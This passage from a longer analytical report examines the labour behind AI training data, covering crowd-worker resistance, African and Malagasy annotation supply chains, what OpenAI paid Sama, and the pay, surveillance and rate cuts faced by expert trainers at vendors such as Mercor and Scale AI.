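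Vendors can also use the social ties that platforms lack. Ettlinger (2017), in *Paradoxes, problems and potentialities of online work platforms*, describes how CloudFactory recruited workers in Nepal through existing Facebook groups, then managed communication among them in person and online. She remarks that the company was "paying perhaps more in identity than cash". This arrangement fits Burawoy's and Friedman's theories better than most platform work does. Workers who belong to a team may stay late to avoid letting it down, and a reputation score cannot easily produce that commitment. The same ties save the company recruitment and management costs.

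Ettlinger is also sceptical about vendors with a social mission. Samasource, as Sama was then called, was a non-profit that aimed to pay a living wage. It reported reaching 10,506 people in 2016 and lifting 11% of them out of poverty. The total includes students and patients as well as workers, so the percentage does not show how labelling work affected annotators. Ettlinger argues that the result was modest because Samasource had to compete with profit-making vendors for contracts and therefore kept pay down. If she is right, a well-meaning manager in Nairobi has limited control over wages, because clients can buy elsewhere.

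### Why unpaid work varies

Pulignano, Grimshaw and colleagues (2024), in *Why does unpaid labour vary among digital labour platforms*, compared five cases from food delivery and online freelancing. They call a platform "open" if workers have considerable freedom to join it, find paid work and decide how to do it, and "closed" if they have little. Freelancers did less unpaid work on relatively open platforms, because their skills and autonomy gave them some control over it. Couriers were better protected on closed platforms, because many people can deliver food and restricted access sheltered those already admitted from competition.

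None of these cases involved microtasks, but the reasoning is useful for them. A microtask site that admits almost anyone, for work many people can do, offers neither kind of protection. Suppose clients post 400 hours of tasks a week and 100 people each spend ten hours online. On average, each gets four hours of paid work and spends six searching. If the site admitted only 50 of them, each could have eight paid hours and two unpaid. Their earnings per hour online would double without any rise in task prices, but the other 50 people would earn nothing.

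The number of workers competing for each task may affect unpaid time more than any method of supervision does. This explanation owes little to Braverman or Burawoy, who wrote about people with regular jobs. But a company that could limit how many workers it admits and chooses not to has still decided who bears the cost of waiting.

### Ratings, forums and an association

Crowd workers can't easily strike when they don't know each other and a stranger can take any task they refuse. Much of their resistance has therefore consisted of sharing information. Lilly Irani, one of the creators of Turkopticon, once posted a task on Mechanical Turk asking workers to write a "Turkers' Bill of Rights". Martin and colleagues recount that workers sent 67 replies, repeatedly complaining about unfair rejections, slow payment, low wages and a lack of response from requesters and Amazon.

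Turkopticon let workers publish their experiences with requesters. Irani and Silberman (2013) describe it as an activist system that also helped workers support each other. Its main achievement was practical, in that workers could avoid requesters who refused to pay, and little-known requesters with good ratings could compete for workers against more established ones. It could not force anyone to pay for rejected work or raise the price of a task. Because it was an add-on to Amazon's pages, its usefulness also depended on Amazon, which had no obligation to it.

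The largest public area on Turker Nation was a "hall of fame/shame" for requesters. Some requesters came there to answer criticism, which gave workers a hearing they seldom got through Amazon. But according to Heiland, 58% of respondents to the ILO's survey did not know of any such place to talk. Some workers who did know of one set out to build their own forum, MTurk Crowd, which workers would own and run democratically.

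Researchers at Stanford and the University of California, San Diego built Dynamo to turn workers' discussions into collective action. Workers proposed campaigns and voted on them. They produced guidelines for academics who used Mechanical Turk and a collective letter asking Jeff Bezos to see them as people. As of 2017, Ettlinger had found no improvement in working conditions from such efforts. She also observed that most people running the forums and tools were not crowd workers themselves, which may make campaigns harder to sustain.

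Together, these efforts did more to increase what Smith calls mobility power than to increase workers' power over the job. A worker with better information can leave a bad requester sooner. If enough workers leave, the requester may have to improve, but it could also wait for newcomers who don't know about the ratings.

Data workers elsewhere have begun to publish research on their own workplaces through a project called the Data Workers' Inquiry. Koebler (2026) interviewed one contributor, Michael Geoffrey Asia, in Nairobi for *'AI Is African Intelligence'*. Asia had spent eight hours a day annotating pornography for a labelling company. He then began a second job chatting with lonely people who believed they were talking to an AI companion or a real partner, using personas that software assigned him. He developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder, and the work damaged his relationship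 with his wife.

Such testimony reveals facts that a pay log can't contain and that confidentiality agreements often keep from the public. It gave Asia a public voice, though there is no sign that it changed his former employers' practices. It also shows how this work can harm someone, but not how often it does. People harmed by a job have more reason to write about it, and Asia is a leading activist as well as a witness.

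He is now secretary general of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, which wants better pay and benefits, mental health care and an end to harsh confidentiality agreements. In February 2026, it held one of its largest events so far, at the Nairobi Arboretum, to recruit members and help them tell their stories. In March it had not yet achieved these aims, so its clearest achievement was bringing workers together.

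One speaker at the event compared the technology companies with the Imperial British East Africa Company and named Apple, Meta and Google's Gemini as opponents. She targeted the top of the supply chain rather than the vendors who hire people in Nairobi. This makes sense if the lead firms set the price, but it is harder for workers to bargain with a company that does not employ them and can deny responsibility for their wages.

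### Is resistance likelier in poorer regions?

Ettlinger suggested in 2017 that resistance might be more likely in poorer regions, because vendors there often gather workers in one place, where they can talk face to face as well as online. Some vendors also have social aims, which she thought could make them more responsive to pressure than an ordinary platform. At the time, the best-known examples of resistance came from the United States.

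The Kenyan association supports the first reason, since several hundred people met in a park in Nairobi, which would have been impossible had they been scattered across the world. Workers can also use the tools their employers use. If a company recruits through Facebook groups, its workers already have the beginnings of a network. But social media alone may not keep them together, and Ettlinger notes that it can divide a movement into separate audiences.

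Ettlinger's second reason looks weaker. Sama began with an explicit mission to reduce poverty, yet it has faced repeated lawsuits over low pay and psychological harm. People seldom sue an employer that has already responded to their complaints. A social mission may give workers an argument against a company, but it doesn't remove the client pressure that Ettlinger herself describes.

Her argument is more about proximity than poverty. It would apply equally to an annotation office in Ohio, and she includes marginalised places in rich countries. Poverty by itself probably makes resistance harder, because a worker with no savings and no other offer risks more by protesting, and a client can move a contract to another country if the protest succeeds. Kenya's active association may exist despite data workers' poverty, because many of them live in the same city and speak the same languages.

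To test the claim, a researcher would have to compare similar workforces in richer and poorer places and count the complaints, stoppages and concessions in each. A list of famous campaigns isn't enough, because it leaves out the offices where nobody dared to organise and the forums that closed after a month.

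## Tracing the firms, contracts and money in the chain

Data workers who want to put pressure on a lead firm first have to identify it. Vendors keep their clients' names confidential, projects have code names, and a labeller's contract may not mention AI. Researchers have therefore pieced the chains together from whatever records they could get. Workers' contracts show what a vendor demanded, company registers show who owns it, and job listings sometimes show that someone has resold a task. Interviews with people at both ends of a chain can establish how instructions travel along it. The price one firm charges another is the hardest to find, and the best-known figure comes from documents that a journalist obtained.

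### A map of African vendors

For *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2026), Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues worked with the African Content Moderators Union, whose leaders had worked for Sama and for Majorel, a vendor now owned by the French outsourcing company Teleperformance. Union members listed the companies they knew, and the team searched corporate websites for each one's headquarters, offices, size and clients. The team needed the members' knowledge because vendors change their names and sometimes describe all their work as "call centre services".

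The team found 17 firms, six with headquarters in Africa, five in North America, four in Europe, and one each in the Middle East and South-East Asia. Only ten of them had active operations in Africa, and those ten operated in 43 of its 55 countries. The paper's summary attributes this reach to all 17. Many of these companies also run call centres, so an office in a country does not prove that anyone there labels data.

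Pidoux and colleagues conclude that the work flows from South to North, mainly to American and European clients, but they had client information for only seven firms. Most of the named clients fit this pattern, including Google, Meta and Nvidia, but Standard Bank and the phone company Vodacom are South African. The headcounts are unusable. One firm, Africashore, is listed with 3,047,956 employees, and the 410,000 given for Teleperformance Nigeria looks like the parent company's worldwide total. The map is useful for identifying firms to investigate, but it doesn't reliably measure the industry's size.

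The team also surveyed 81 workers, nearly all of them in Kenya and most of them former Sama employees. About 81% of those who answered the pay question earned $500 a month or less, compared with a Kenyan average of $590. Asked which companies they had worked for, 15 people ticked Facebook or Meta, and four of those named no vendor. Some had probably worked for Meta through a vendor and regarded Meta as their real employer.

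### Getting hold of the contracts

Vendors often don't give workers copies of what they sign. To get around this, Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, used European data protection law, which lets people demand a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. They argued that the law covered African workers at Teleperformance and Sama because Teleperformance has its headquarters in Paris and Sama has an office in the Netherlands. Five former workers sent requests, and both companies answered, so no court had to rule on the argument.

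The process took from November 2024 to March 2025. Four of the five received a contract or appointment letter, and the two from Sama also received their confidentiality agreements. The documents are more specific than most testimony:

- Teleperformance required 45 to 48 hours a week, on shifts that supervisors assigned, with more hours if the business needed them.
- Sama renewed one worker's contract twice for a year, then for one week, then for three months.
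- Teleperformance described people who moderated content as "customer service representatives", and its basic pay was 30,000 or 36,000 Kenyan shillings a month. Sama paid 40,000 plus an allowance of 20,000.
- Both companies offered bonuses of up to 20% of gross pay for meeting targets that the contracts did not state.
- Sama's confidentiality agreement covered information about employees as well as clients, and continued for five years after the job ended.

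Five union activists are not a representative sample, but the evidence comes from the companies' own records, which they can hardly dismiss as a grievance. The gaps in those records matter as much. One Sama worker got no payslips and found a performance rating deleted, and Teleperformance said that it had erased appraisals and attendance records. A researcher would need these files to find out whether the pace of work rose while pay stayed the same. The method also reaches only personal data, so even with persistence it can't reveal the price a client pays a vendor.

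GIZ's *Fragmented Responsibility* (2026) covers more countries in less detail. The Indian research group Aapti Institute wrote it after interviewing experts and holding one consultation each on Africa, South-East Asia and South Asia. Participants in all three described very low pay, close software surveillance and several layers of subcontracting. African participants added that workers could not tell which firm was responsible for wages or complaints. South-East Asian participants compared the industry with garment-making and said that national AI strategies ignored labour. South Asian participants worried most about legal status, because workers whom platforms class as independent contractors have no right to a minimum wage.

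GIZ reports a consensus that the layers of the supply chain "deliberately" obscure accountability. Consultations are good evidence that workers can't find out who is responsible, but they can't establish why firms built the chains that way. A client that only wanted cheap labour in many languages might end up with the same layers.

### Winning a job and passing it on

Chains also form on freelance platforms, which supposedly connect clients and workers directly. A Mauritian student in Kuala Lumpur applied for a writing job listed at $50 and offered to do it for $15. Another freelancer won it with a bid of $23, then offered it to her for $3.50. At that price, the winner would keep $19.50, or 85% of the client's payment, before platform fees.

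The client had rejected a cheaper bid from the person who might end up doing the work, presumably because the winning freelancer had a better record. The completed job then improves the winner's record further. A transcriber in the Philippines got most of her work from freelancers who passed on jobs they had won. Some of them had more than 500 reviews. They gave her two to four hours for jobs that ordinary clients gave her days to finish.

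Marx wrote in his chapter on piece wages that middlemen like these lived on the difference between what the capitalist paid and what reached the worker. That fits the student's case, in which someone resold a whole job. His description is less fair to a freelancer who splits up a large order, finds people for each part and corrects their mistakes, because the client would otherwise have to pay someone else to do that. Nobody knows how common either kind of middleman is. Even the platforms may not be able to count resold jobs, because they look like ordinary new jobs in the records.

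### From Paris to Antananarivo

Le Ludec, Cornet and Casilli (2023) give the fullest account of a single chain in *The problem with annotation*. They interviewed 26 data workers in Madagascar and eight people at French start-ups. One start-up made a canteen till that recognises the food on a customer's tray. Its staff in Paris wrote a guide to the labels and sent it to a vendor with about 100 workers in Antananarivo, the capital. Team leaders there trained the annotators and started checking their work an hour or two after it began.

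An annotator who did not recognise a dish asked her team leader, who could ask staff in Paris through a shared chat channel. The Paris staff then revised the guide, and the vendor sometimes had to redo the work. When customers began leaving phones on their trays, the start-up told the annotators to mark those too, so its software could blur them. The start-up's chief executive said he preferred this arrangement to Mechanical Turk because it let him "keep a hand on almost-employees".

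In The Conversation, members of the same project describe a wider study of 22 Paris firms and ten Malagasy vendors, with 147 interviews in Madagascar and questionnaires from 296 workers. Most workers earned between €96 and €126 a month, while team supervisors earned eight to ten times as much. French clients managed the workforce almost directly and installed their own middle managers. French owners held 26 of the 48 digital-service businesses in Madagascar's tax-free zones, and Malagasy owners held nine. When the formal vendors ran short of workers, they passed work to informal businesses. *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Casilli, Tubaro and colleagues, 2024) reports wide pay gaps between formal and informal workers.

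*Where does AI come from?* (2025) reports that Malagasy data workers earn about as much as other people in local outsourcing. The local job market probably sets their wage, and the chain determines who gets the rest of the money. The article in The Conversation attributes the low pay partly to the length of the chain, because every firm takes a cut. But if call-centre staff earn the same, the number of firms in the AI chain can't be what holds annotators' pay down.

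Clients could afford to pay more, because annotation made up 1% to 5% of an AI project's cost. Doubling the vendor's price would add at most 5% to the total. Short contracts are also avoidable, since the formal Malagasy vendors generally employed people permanently.

### What OpenAI paid Sama

In late 2021 OpenAI hired Sama to label passages describing sexual abuse, hate speech and violence so it could train a filter for such material. Billy Perrigo reported the terms in Time magazine in January 2023. The contracts were worth about $200,000 in total, and OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Ordinary labellers took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour after tax, and the analysts who checked their work took home up to $2. Sama gave a higher range of $1.46 to $3.74, but didn't say which jobs paid the most.

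At the $12.50 an hour OpenAI paid Sama, $200,000 buys 16,000 hours of labour, about eight people's work for a year. Labellers taking home $1.40 an hour would receive $22,400 of that. The real totals were lower because Sama ended the work early. GIZ notes that American contractors on ChatGPT earned around $15 an hour, more than Sama's rate, which also covered the office and supervisors.

The $11.10 between the price and the labeller's pay is not profit. Sama told Time that the price also covered infrastructure, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders. In the following breakdown only the price and the take-home pay reflect Perrigo's figures, and the other amounts are invented:

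| Where the $12.50 might go | Per billed hour |
| --- | --- |
| Labeller's take-home pay | $1.40 |
| Her taxes and social contributions | $0.30 |
| Share of analysts' and team leaders' pay | $0.90 |
| Paid hours that the vendor can't bill | $0.65 |
| Office, computers, software and counselling | $2.00 |
| Sales and head office | $3.00 |
| Left for profit, interest and company tax | $4.25 |

The fourth row assumes that a fifth of paid hours go on training, counselling and waiting for work. If half of paid hours did, the bottom row would show only $2.30. If instead the office and head office cost twice as much as assumed, Sama would lose 75 cents an hour. The published figures are therefore consistent with either a very profitable contract or a loss.

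They are also a poor measure of exploitation. Dividing the $11.10 by the labeller's $1.40 gives a rate of 793%, but that counts the analysts' wages and the electricity bill as surplus. Comparing the $4.25 with the $3.25 that the vendor spends on labour in the first four rows gives 131%. Marx held that selling a product adds no value to it, so he would have counted the cost of sales as part of the surplus. If the whole $3.00 for sales and head office is counted as surplus, the rate is 223%.

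The gap is also an unreliable measure of surplus, because a client that bargains the price down takes some of the surplus from the vendor. If OpenAI had paid $9, the gap would have been $3.50 smaller, although the labellers would have done the same work for the same pay. Measuring the whole surplus would require knowing what the labels were worth to OpenAI, which nobody has published. On Cohen's or Wright's account, even that figure would not settle whether the owners were entitled to their share.

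The contract is better evidence on the narrower question of whether the client's price forced Sama to pay so little. Paying a labeller another $1.40 an hour would have doubled their take-home pay and used about 11% of the price. Unless its overheads were very high, Sama had some room to pay more.

### Vendors with a social mission

Sama practised "impact sourcing", giving outsourced work to people from poor or disadvantaged groups. GIZ repeats Sama's claim to have helped at least 55,000 people out of poverty, along with critics' reply that the model depends on the same low wages as ordinary outsourcing. Both could be right, because someone with no other offer gains the most from such a job and is also in the weakest position to complain about it.

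In *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) studied two impact-sourcing companies, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia. Clients and managers imposed the categories that annotators had to apply. The companies' social mission affected hiring far more than it affected who made the decisions.

Outside scrutiny has had some effect. Tighanimine and colleagues recount that Sama at first met none of Fairwork's standards. It then made 24 policy changes and scored five out of ten in 2023, but fell to three in the next assessment. A client could instead look for B Corp certification, a label for companies with high social and environmental standards. Until the reforms that began in 2026, a company needed only 80 out of 200 points overall to qualify, so good environmental scores could make up for poor treatment of workers.

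### Chains within one country, and chains that follow a language

A 's supply chain for data labour can have a similar structure within one country. In 2024 China's National Data Administration chose seven cities, including Datong and Baoding, as bases for data labelling. A developer in Beijing can buy labels from a cheaper city under the same national law and in the same language. The news site Rest of World reported in 2023 that vocational schools were supplying student interns for this work. A student who needs the internship to graduate can't easily leave, whoever the client is. Regional differences and rules that tie people to a job can therefore have some of the same effects as differences between countries.

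Many cross-border chains follow colonial ties. France once ruled Madagascar and is now the largest overseas client of its business services, according to *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (2025). Even when the task is annotating pictures of canteen trays, the guide and the questions about it are in French, which most of the annotators learned at school or in classes. GIZ likewise links the Philippines' large moderation industry to English and to the country's past under American rule.

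Casilli (2017), in *Digital Labor Studies Go Global*, argued against calling such arrangements colonialism because comparisons with empire and slavery obscure what is new about them. He preferred "coloniality", meaning hierarchies of race, knowledge and language that outlast colonial rule. The term suits Madagascar, where France no longer governs but French firms own much of the industry. It is less useful for Egypt, a former British protectorate whose data companies also serve French clients. Colonial history helps explain where clients look first, but they can still choose a supplier elsewhere.

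### Who controls the work?

The answer depends on the decision and on the kind of chain:

| Decision | Open microtask platform | Vendor's office | Vendor's own platform |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What counts as a correct answer | Requester | Lead firm | Lead firm, through the vendor |
| Workers' pay | Requester | Vendor, within the contract price | Vendor, within the contract price |
| Hours and pace | Worker, within the time limit | Vendor, to the client's deadline | Worker, when the vendor offers tasks |
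| Who loses access to work | Platform, using requesters' verdicts | Vendor, or the client if it ends the project | Vendor |

In the offices where much data work now happens, the lead firm controls the product while the vendor manages the workers. The evidence of the lead firm's control is strongest in Madagascar, where researchers could read the instructions as they arrived from Paris. The vendor there was close to what value chain theory calls captive, since two French clients provided most of its work. The Kenyan evidence is more mixed. OpenAI told Time that it had set no productivity targets and had left pay and mental health care to Sama. The contracts that the former moderators recovered gave the vendors control over hours, place of work and dismissal.

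Vendors use that power in ways their clients may not have ordered. GIZ cites an investigation that reported that some workers in the Philippines lost days off because a teammate had missed a target. Platforms have similar power only where they also sell the finished data.

Neither a lead firm nor a vendor can therefore plausibly claim that the other controls everything. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that investigates multinationals, reports that Dublin workers at Covalen, a vendor that does AI training and other work for Meta, went on strike in January 2026. They demanded union recognition, higher wages, and better leave and redundancy terms. Covalen could grant all of these itself, but Meta could still end the contract or give the next one to a cheaper vendor.

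## Company records and reporting on expert AI trainers

Most workers in the Kenyan and Malagasy chains judged things that any careful adult could judge, such as whether a passage was violent. In 2025 and 2026 AI developers also bought a great deal of work from programmers, doctors, lawyers and other graduates, sometimes at more than $100 an hour. Anyone who accepts Braverman's argument that employers divide skilled work to make it cheaper has to explain this boom. Outsiders know about it mainly from job advertisements, company statements and journalism, each of which has its own bias.

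Dzieza (2026), who interviewed more than 30 of these workers for a feature in The Verge, attributes the demand for them to the difficulty of checking some kinds of model output during training. Models improved quickly at programming because a computer can check whether code runs. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so developers pay professionals to write tests for such work.

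### One task, from question to checklist

*DAYJOB* (2026), a set of tests that the data vendor Surge AI built from professional tax work, opens with a client called Anna, who is selling her flat and asks whether October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. American homeowners can usually exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from tax if they lived in the property for two of the five years before the sale. Anna moved out in August 2024, so both dates qualify. An AI agent worked this out but did not warn her that she would lose the exclusion if the sale slipped past about the end of August 2027.

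An accountant who turns such a case into training data does several jobs, though a vendor may split them among different people:

1. She writes Anna's question and tries it on the model. Developers often want only "stumpers", requests that the model fails, so if it answers well she has to think of something harder.
2. She writes a rubric, a checklist that defines a good answer. It might give three points for finding that both dates qualify, four for the August 2027 warning and one for plain language. The agent's answer would score four out of eight at best.
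3. She writes the ideal answer, which the trade calls a "golden output".
4. She may also write a "reasoning trace", which sets out every step she took as if a chatbot were thinking to itself.
5. Other workers check her rubric and use it to grade the model's answers.

Each task can take hours, but software can then apply the rubric to any number of new answers. Suppose the accountant spends six hours on a task at $90 an hour, earning $540. If the developer scores 10,000 answers with her rubric, her pay comes to 5.4 cents an answer, less than the 7.5 cents the invented vendor in earlier examples received for one photograph.

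Some projects are much larger, such as what Mercor, another vendor, calls "world-building". A team of consultants or lawyers role-plays an office and produces a hundred or more e-mails, slides and forecasts. A second team uses these documents to invent tasks that the model fails.

### Firms, terms and pay

Three 19-year-olds founded Mercor in 2023 as a recruitment site. Surge AI hires through a platform called Data Annotation Tech, and Scale AI hires experts through Outlier. In December 2026, Turing, a San Francisco company that also supplies AI developers, was advertising for contract doctors on AITraining.jobs. The advertisement, *Medical Experts*, gave no rate of pay.

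Contrary Research reports that applicants to Mercor have a 20-minute interview with an AI and may retake it up to three times. One recruit told Dzieza that she then had to pass a background check and install monitoring software. Mercor treats its trainers as independent contractors, without paid leave or overtime pay. It sets no fixed hours, and Fortune (2026) reports that some work 10 hours a week and others 40 or more. A Mercor spokesperson told Dzieza that a project could "extend, pause, or end at any time".

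Workers must also keep quiet about what they do. One Mercor agreement lets them describe their work only in broad terms, without naming the client. Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the industry since the mid-2010s, told Dzieza that this silence is the developers' "pricing power", because trainers who can't prove what they have done can't charge more for it. In Smith's terms, the secrecy reduces the trainers' mobility power. It probably does most harm to people whose main experience is in data work, since a lawyer can still show her law degree.

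Advertised pay varies enormously. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares median hourly rates on vendors' job boards in all countries, as of 4 December 2026:

| Field | Highest-paying platform | Lowest-paying platform | Platforms compared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) | 15 |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI) | 11 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) | 17 |
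| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | 18 |

These rates are hard to compare, because a finance job may call for an investment banker or a bookkeeper, and the platforms hire in different countries. The site, which earns referral fees from some vendors, nonetheless presents them as rates for the same kind of work. The most striking rates are for narrow specialisms. In October 2026 recruiters offered civil rights attorneys $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

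Advertisements are a poor guide to what the typical trainer earns. An advertisement for one surgeon counts as much as one for 5,000 people who tag videos, so the median advertised rate of $50 in AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) is probably well above the median worker's pay. Hiring records are closer to actual earnings. Cunningham's *Teaching AI to think* (2026) describes data from her employer, the hiring company Deel, in which about 30% of AI trainers earned $15 to $20 an hour, 19% earned $50 to $75, and only 6% earned $100 or more.

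The same data show a large gender gap in pay, which the ILO's survey mostly did not find for microtasks. Male trainers in the United States earned a median of $50 an hour and women $30. Cunningham attributes the gap to specialism, since women held 55% of the psychology posts but only 26% of the mathematics posts. This does not explain why psychology pays less, and Rubery's argument that "skill" partly reflects bargaining power would apply here too.

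### Checking Mercor's numbers

Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, has said that the company pays an average of $95 an hour and that Scale and Surge pay about $30. Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers* reports this along with Mercor's statement that it manages over 30,000 contractors and pays them more than $1.5 million a day. That comes to about $50 each a day, or $350 a week. An average of $95 an hour is consistent with these figures only if contractors average less than four hours of work a week. If they averaged ten hours, they would earn about $35 an hour.

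Mercor has also used the 30,000 figure inconsistently, for the number of contractors it manages, the number who work on its platform each week and the number it hired in 2025. Some of its 2025 payment records may be unreliable. A former employee told Gazetteer SF that a colleague who managed a project for Anthropic often paid contractors through the app Venmo and logged the money as "special bonuses". Mercor's spokesperson said the founders did not know about the practice.

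A financial document that The Information obtained in July 2026 is better evidence, because Mercor did not write it for the public, though it may have written it for investors. According to the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi (2026), the document shows that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025, and paid about two-thirds of it to contractors. By comparison, a Sama labeller took home about 11% of what OpenAI paid for an hour of her work, although Sama's price also had to cover an office and supervisors.

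Expert trainers can still be exploited in Marx's sense. Mercor keeps about 50 cents for each dollar it pays them, before its own costs, and the developer may gain far more from the finished data. Mercor expects its gross margin to rise from 33% in the second quarter to 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. If contractors' pay remained its main direct cost, their share of revenue would fall below half by 2030. But Mercor could also raise its margin by selling products that need less labour, so the forecast does not necessarily mean lower hourly rates.

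### Meta buys into Scale AI

In June 2025 Meta paid around $15 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI, which valued the vendor at more than $29 billion, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). Other outlets put the price at $14.3 billion. Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to work on its AI research but kept his seat on Scale's board.

Scale also worked for Meta's competitors, and a developer's orders can reveal where its model is weak. Google, Scale's largest client, had planned to pay it $200 million that year, according to a Reuters report cited in *Google may cut ties with Scale AI after Meta's $14.3B stake* (Çelebi, 2025). Google reportedly began talks with other vendors, and Fortune (2025) named Microsoft and xAI as clients also looking to pull back.

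OpenAI's departure from Scale is weak evidence that Meta's investment drove clients away. OpenAI's finance chief first said that the company would keep working with Scale. Days later, Metz (2025) reported in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* that OpenAI was leaving. According to Johnivan (2025) in *OpenAI Begins ‘Phasing Out’ Scale AI, but It’s Not Because of Meta*, OpenAI maintained that it had decided to leave before Meta invested.

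Mercor's head of product told Business Insider that the company was picking up projects from clients who had left Scale. In value chain terms, the links between clients and suppliers were close to modular, since even a client with a $200 million budget could switch suppliers at short notice. Workers could not move so easily, because a trainer with a good record on Outlier had to apply to Mercor as a newcomer.

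### Does expert work refute the deskilling thesis?

Data labelling was a common example of work cut into mindless pieces, but vendors now pay for judgement that takes years to acquire. They have also been dropping simpler work. Business Insider reports that xAI eliminated more than 500 labellers in September 2025 to focus on specialists, and that Scale cut a team of generalist contractors the following month. HireArt, a recruitment company, found that generalists in the United States earned $12.50 to $15.50 an hour, while engineers and lawyers earned $80 to more than $150, according to Briefly's *AI model training needs are changing*. The generalist range is close to the $15 median in the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity.

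However, the people who did the simple work have not become more skilled. When a developer buys work from tax lawyers instead of image labellers, the average skill in data work rises even if nobody learns anything. The lawyers also need no more knowledge of tax to write a rubric than to practise tax law.

Defenders of Braverman can also point to what the experts produce. *How today’s AI trainers could be tomorrow’s displaced workers*, Business Report's summary of a Bloomberg story, describes Mercor's recruits breaking their jobs down into step-by-step tasks. Mercor is paying experts to write down the kind of unwritten knowledge that Taylor wanted managers to collect from craftsmen. A worker with a master's degree in linguistics told Dzieza that he used to submit three or four rubrics a week. By late 2025 the model could answer almost anything he asked, and he was lucky to finish one. Five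 months after the project ended, he had not found another.

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* suggests that this process has not gone very far. The company found that 924 of the 18,797 tasks in a US government catalogue of occupations, about 5%, appear in AI tests. The map leaves out tests on which models already score near the maximum and private training data, which is most of what Mercor sells, so the true share is higher, perhaps much higher.

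The working conditions also fit the critique. Many experts are paid by the hour, which brings back the employer's problem of getting enough effort for the time paid. Mercor addresses this with a program called Insightful, which recorded everything one screenwriter, Chris, did on his computer. Mercor could deduct time that the program classed as unproductive. The company also sets target times, and managers threatened to remove people who missed them.

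A retail expert's target fell from eight hours a task to five, then to three and a half. At a hypothetical rate of $50 an hour, her pay per task would drop from $400 to $175. If she still needed eight hours and worked the other four and a half with the tracker off, she would earn about $22 an hour. Chris did unpaid work in this way. The retail expert instead switched off the tracker and asked a chatbot to help her, which the vendor forbids. The pressure for speed therefore undermined the human expertise that the client was paying for.

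Friedman thought firms would give autonomy to the workers they most needed to keep. Mercor's early recruits did report good treatment and human supervisors they could question, but conditions worsened as projects went on. Experts may be less scarce than their pay suggests. Handshake, a job site for young graduates that also recruits AI trainers, found in August 2025 that its listings had fallen by more than 16% in a year while applications per listing rose by 26%. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists laid-off professionals and underemployed writers among those who take the work.

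### Rate cuts and sudden closures

The best-documented pay cut happened in November 2025. Mercor closed Musen, a project for Meta that employed more than 5,000 people at its peak, after telling workers it would last until the end of the year. It then offered them another project, Nova, at $16 an hour instead of $21. Mercor promised steadier work and a higher limit on weekly hours, but a worker would have needed 31% more hours to earn the same. One worker told Business Insider that they had wanted to boycott Nova but couldn't afford to.

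Although some Musen workers were professionals, they tagged Instagram videos and ranked models' answers, so their pay is weak evidence of rates for doctors or lawyers. There is less evidence on expert projects. One writer's second rubric project was harder than her first and paid $8 an hour less. Nearly every Mercor worker Dzieza spoke to said that demands rose, deadlines shortened and pay fell as projects continued.

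People across the industry gave him an explanation close to the causal claim in value chain research. A developer finds that its model is weak in chemistry and orders data from a vendor, then pauses the job to see whether the data help. The developer returns with new instructions that make each task slower. The vendor has already quoted a price, so it cuts pay or demands faster work. A senior employee at one large vendor said that developers withhold information from vendors too.

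These accounts are fairly trustworthy. Dzieza's interviewees worked for several vendors and described the same practices, and Business Insider saw the e-mail that closed Musen. Mercor called that report "inaccurate" but would not identify an error. But most of Dzieza's workers used pseudonyms, and contented trainers have less reason to contact a journalist. Dzieza also met a playwright who was making $10,000 a month. Many articles, such as Futurism's *Short Changed*, retell Business Insider's story, so the coverage contains less independent evidence than its volume suggests. The reporting is good evidence that vendors use these practices, but it can't show what share of expert projects end badly.

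Expert pay refutes the popular version of the deskilling thesis, in which all work becomes simpler and cheaper. It is weaker evidence against Braverman's own version, which concerned who holds the knowledge and makes the plans. An accountant who writes a rubric decides what counts as a good answer, so she does more of the planning than a Mechanical Turk worker did. But she does not choose what the developer records, and she loses control of the rubric once she hands it over.

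Her rubric also directs a machine, whereas Taylor's instructions directed other workers. Accountants may lose their jobs as a result, which is a different harm from having their jobs simplified. Chris drafted episodes of a television show until the producers cut the crew and used ChatGPT. To test for deskilling, a researcher would have to find out whether the people who stayed still plan episodes or mainly correct the software's drafts.

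### Do models now label the data?

Software does a growing share of labelling, often after people have labelled a small sample. CSET's *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, a study by Georgetown University researchers, looked for AI jobs among 56,000 American job postings. Experts labelled one set, and the team then sped up the rest with Snorkel Flow, a program that uses "weak supervision" to combine rough rules and other imperfect signals into labels. Models also grade other models' answers using rubrics that people wrote.

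Simulated workplaces, in which a model practises a task in imitation software and learns from whether it succeeds, may further reduce the need for human judgement. Some researchers think these training environments could replace human feedback in certain cases, and in July 2026 Mercor bought a company that designs them. But someone has to build the environments, and Surge's tax tests contain 50 environments and 1,789 files.

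Vendors forbid trainers to use AI, partly because models tend to get worse when trained on other models' output and partly because vendors sell human expertise. Sarah Gumpinger, who builds software that gives feedback to trainee professionals, told Cunningham that AI-written practice answers were too predictable for training the software. Her company hires 25 to 50 people to write answers for a single exercise. She added that the work shrinks as the AI improves.

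### Is the workforce growing?

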